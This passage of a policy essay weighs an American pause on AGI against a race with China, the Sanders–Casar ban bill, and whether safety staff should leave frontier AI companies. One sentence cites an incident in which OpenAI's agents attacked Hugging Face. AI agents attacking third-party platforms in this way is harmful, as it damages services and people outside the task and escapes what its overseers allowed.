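Aguirre argues that delaying AGI unnecessarily is safer than building it too soon. If AGI has some enormous benefit that other AI can't provide, people can still have it later, but a catastrophe may be irreversible. He also rejects the idea that the winner of an American–Chinese race would control the result. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, describes the race as deciding "which nation superintelligence gets first". It instead proposes an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips, provably safe software and AI for science. The Genesis Mission has since supplied something like the scientific part, though it uses general models and is partly intended to compete with China.

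The opposing view is that a country can't safely wait while its rival continues. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* argues against an American moratorium because China is not slowing down. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but he opposes a permanent, unilateral ban.

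China's refusal to stop alone is weak evidence about whether it would stop together with the United States. In the two-developer game, both sides build without an agreement, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to address this by directing the United States to seek international agreements, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. But the American ban would not wait for those agreements, so other countries could benefit from American restraint without giving anything in return.

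How much time a leader gains by pausing depends partly on how its rival makes progress. Suppose that the leader is eight months ahead and stops completely. A rival that keeps its usual pace catches up in eight months. If 40% of that pace came from copying the leader's products and published methods, the rival slows down once there is nothing new to copy, and takes about 13 months. If frustrated engineers and investors move to the rival and raise its pace by a quarter, it needs only about six and a half. (These numbers are invented.)

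The leader also has to use the time well. Eight months of research on controlling agents would help little if the rival then built agents without using any of it. A leader that pauses should therefore publish its safety methods, even if it keeps its capabilities secret. Unlike a complete halt, science-first ordering would also let it keep improving specialised systems during the pause. The country would still get better medicines and materials, so its government would find the pause easier to defend.

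I put more weight on the case for a pause that ends if others refuse to join than on the case for a permanent ban by one country.

A temporary pause risks less if the rival keeps building, and the offer to extend it gives the rival a reason to agree.

In the United States, even a temporary pause looked unlikely in late 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The company heads' calls make sense in the game, where each developer prefers a rule that binds everyone to building alongside its rivals. But Aguirre observes that AI companies usually support reasonable regulation in general and then oppose each particular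 law.

### Pressure from employees

Employees can pressure a company without waiting for Congress, and some have supported legislation while keeping their jobs. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, said the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

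Others have left, including Benton, whose *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On this account, moving to a more careful leading company would not solve the problem, because it would face the same competition.

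On 8 October 2026, in a letter published by the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers himself, believing what he needed to believe to continue research he loved. Bengio also had an interest in the outcome because his organisation, LawZero, was trying to hire many more staff, though he had founded it for the same reasons he gave employees for leaving.

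The usual reply is that people who leave lose their influence. Safety staff can test a model before release, object to a launch and notice problems that outsiders never hear about. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who object less. In the break-even model, if safety researchers leave, a (the pace of safety work) could fall while b (the pace of general AI) stays the same. A company slows down more when the people who train its models leave, but those people may be less likely to respond to an appeal about safety.

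But leaving does not always end a person's influence. Benton was about to join METR, and an outside evaluator can publish criticism that an employee would have to keep private, although the company may redact much of the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. Researchers who move to LawZero can work on a predictor without helping to sell agents.

A company can replace one researcher fairly easily, but might have to delay a model if a hundred left together or threatened to. A public threat with a specific demand, such as a pause that applied only if other companies joined, would give managers a way to keep their staff, while individual resignations give them much less to negotiate over.

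Staff pressure, like a law in one country, leaves some rivals free to carry on as before. It makes building general agents harder only for companies whose employees are worried and able to leave.
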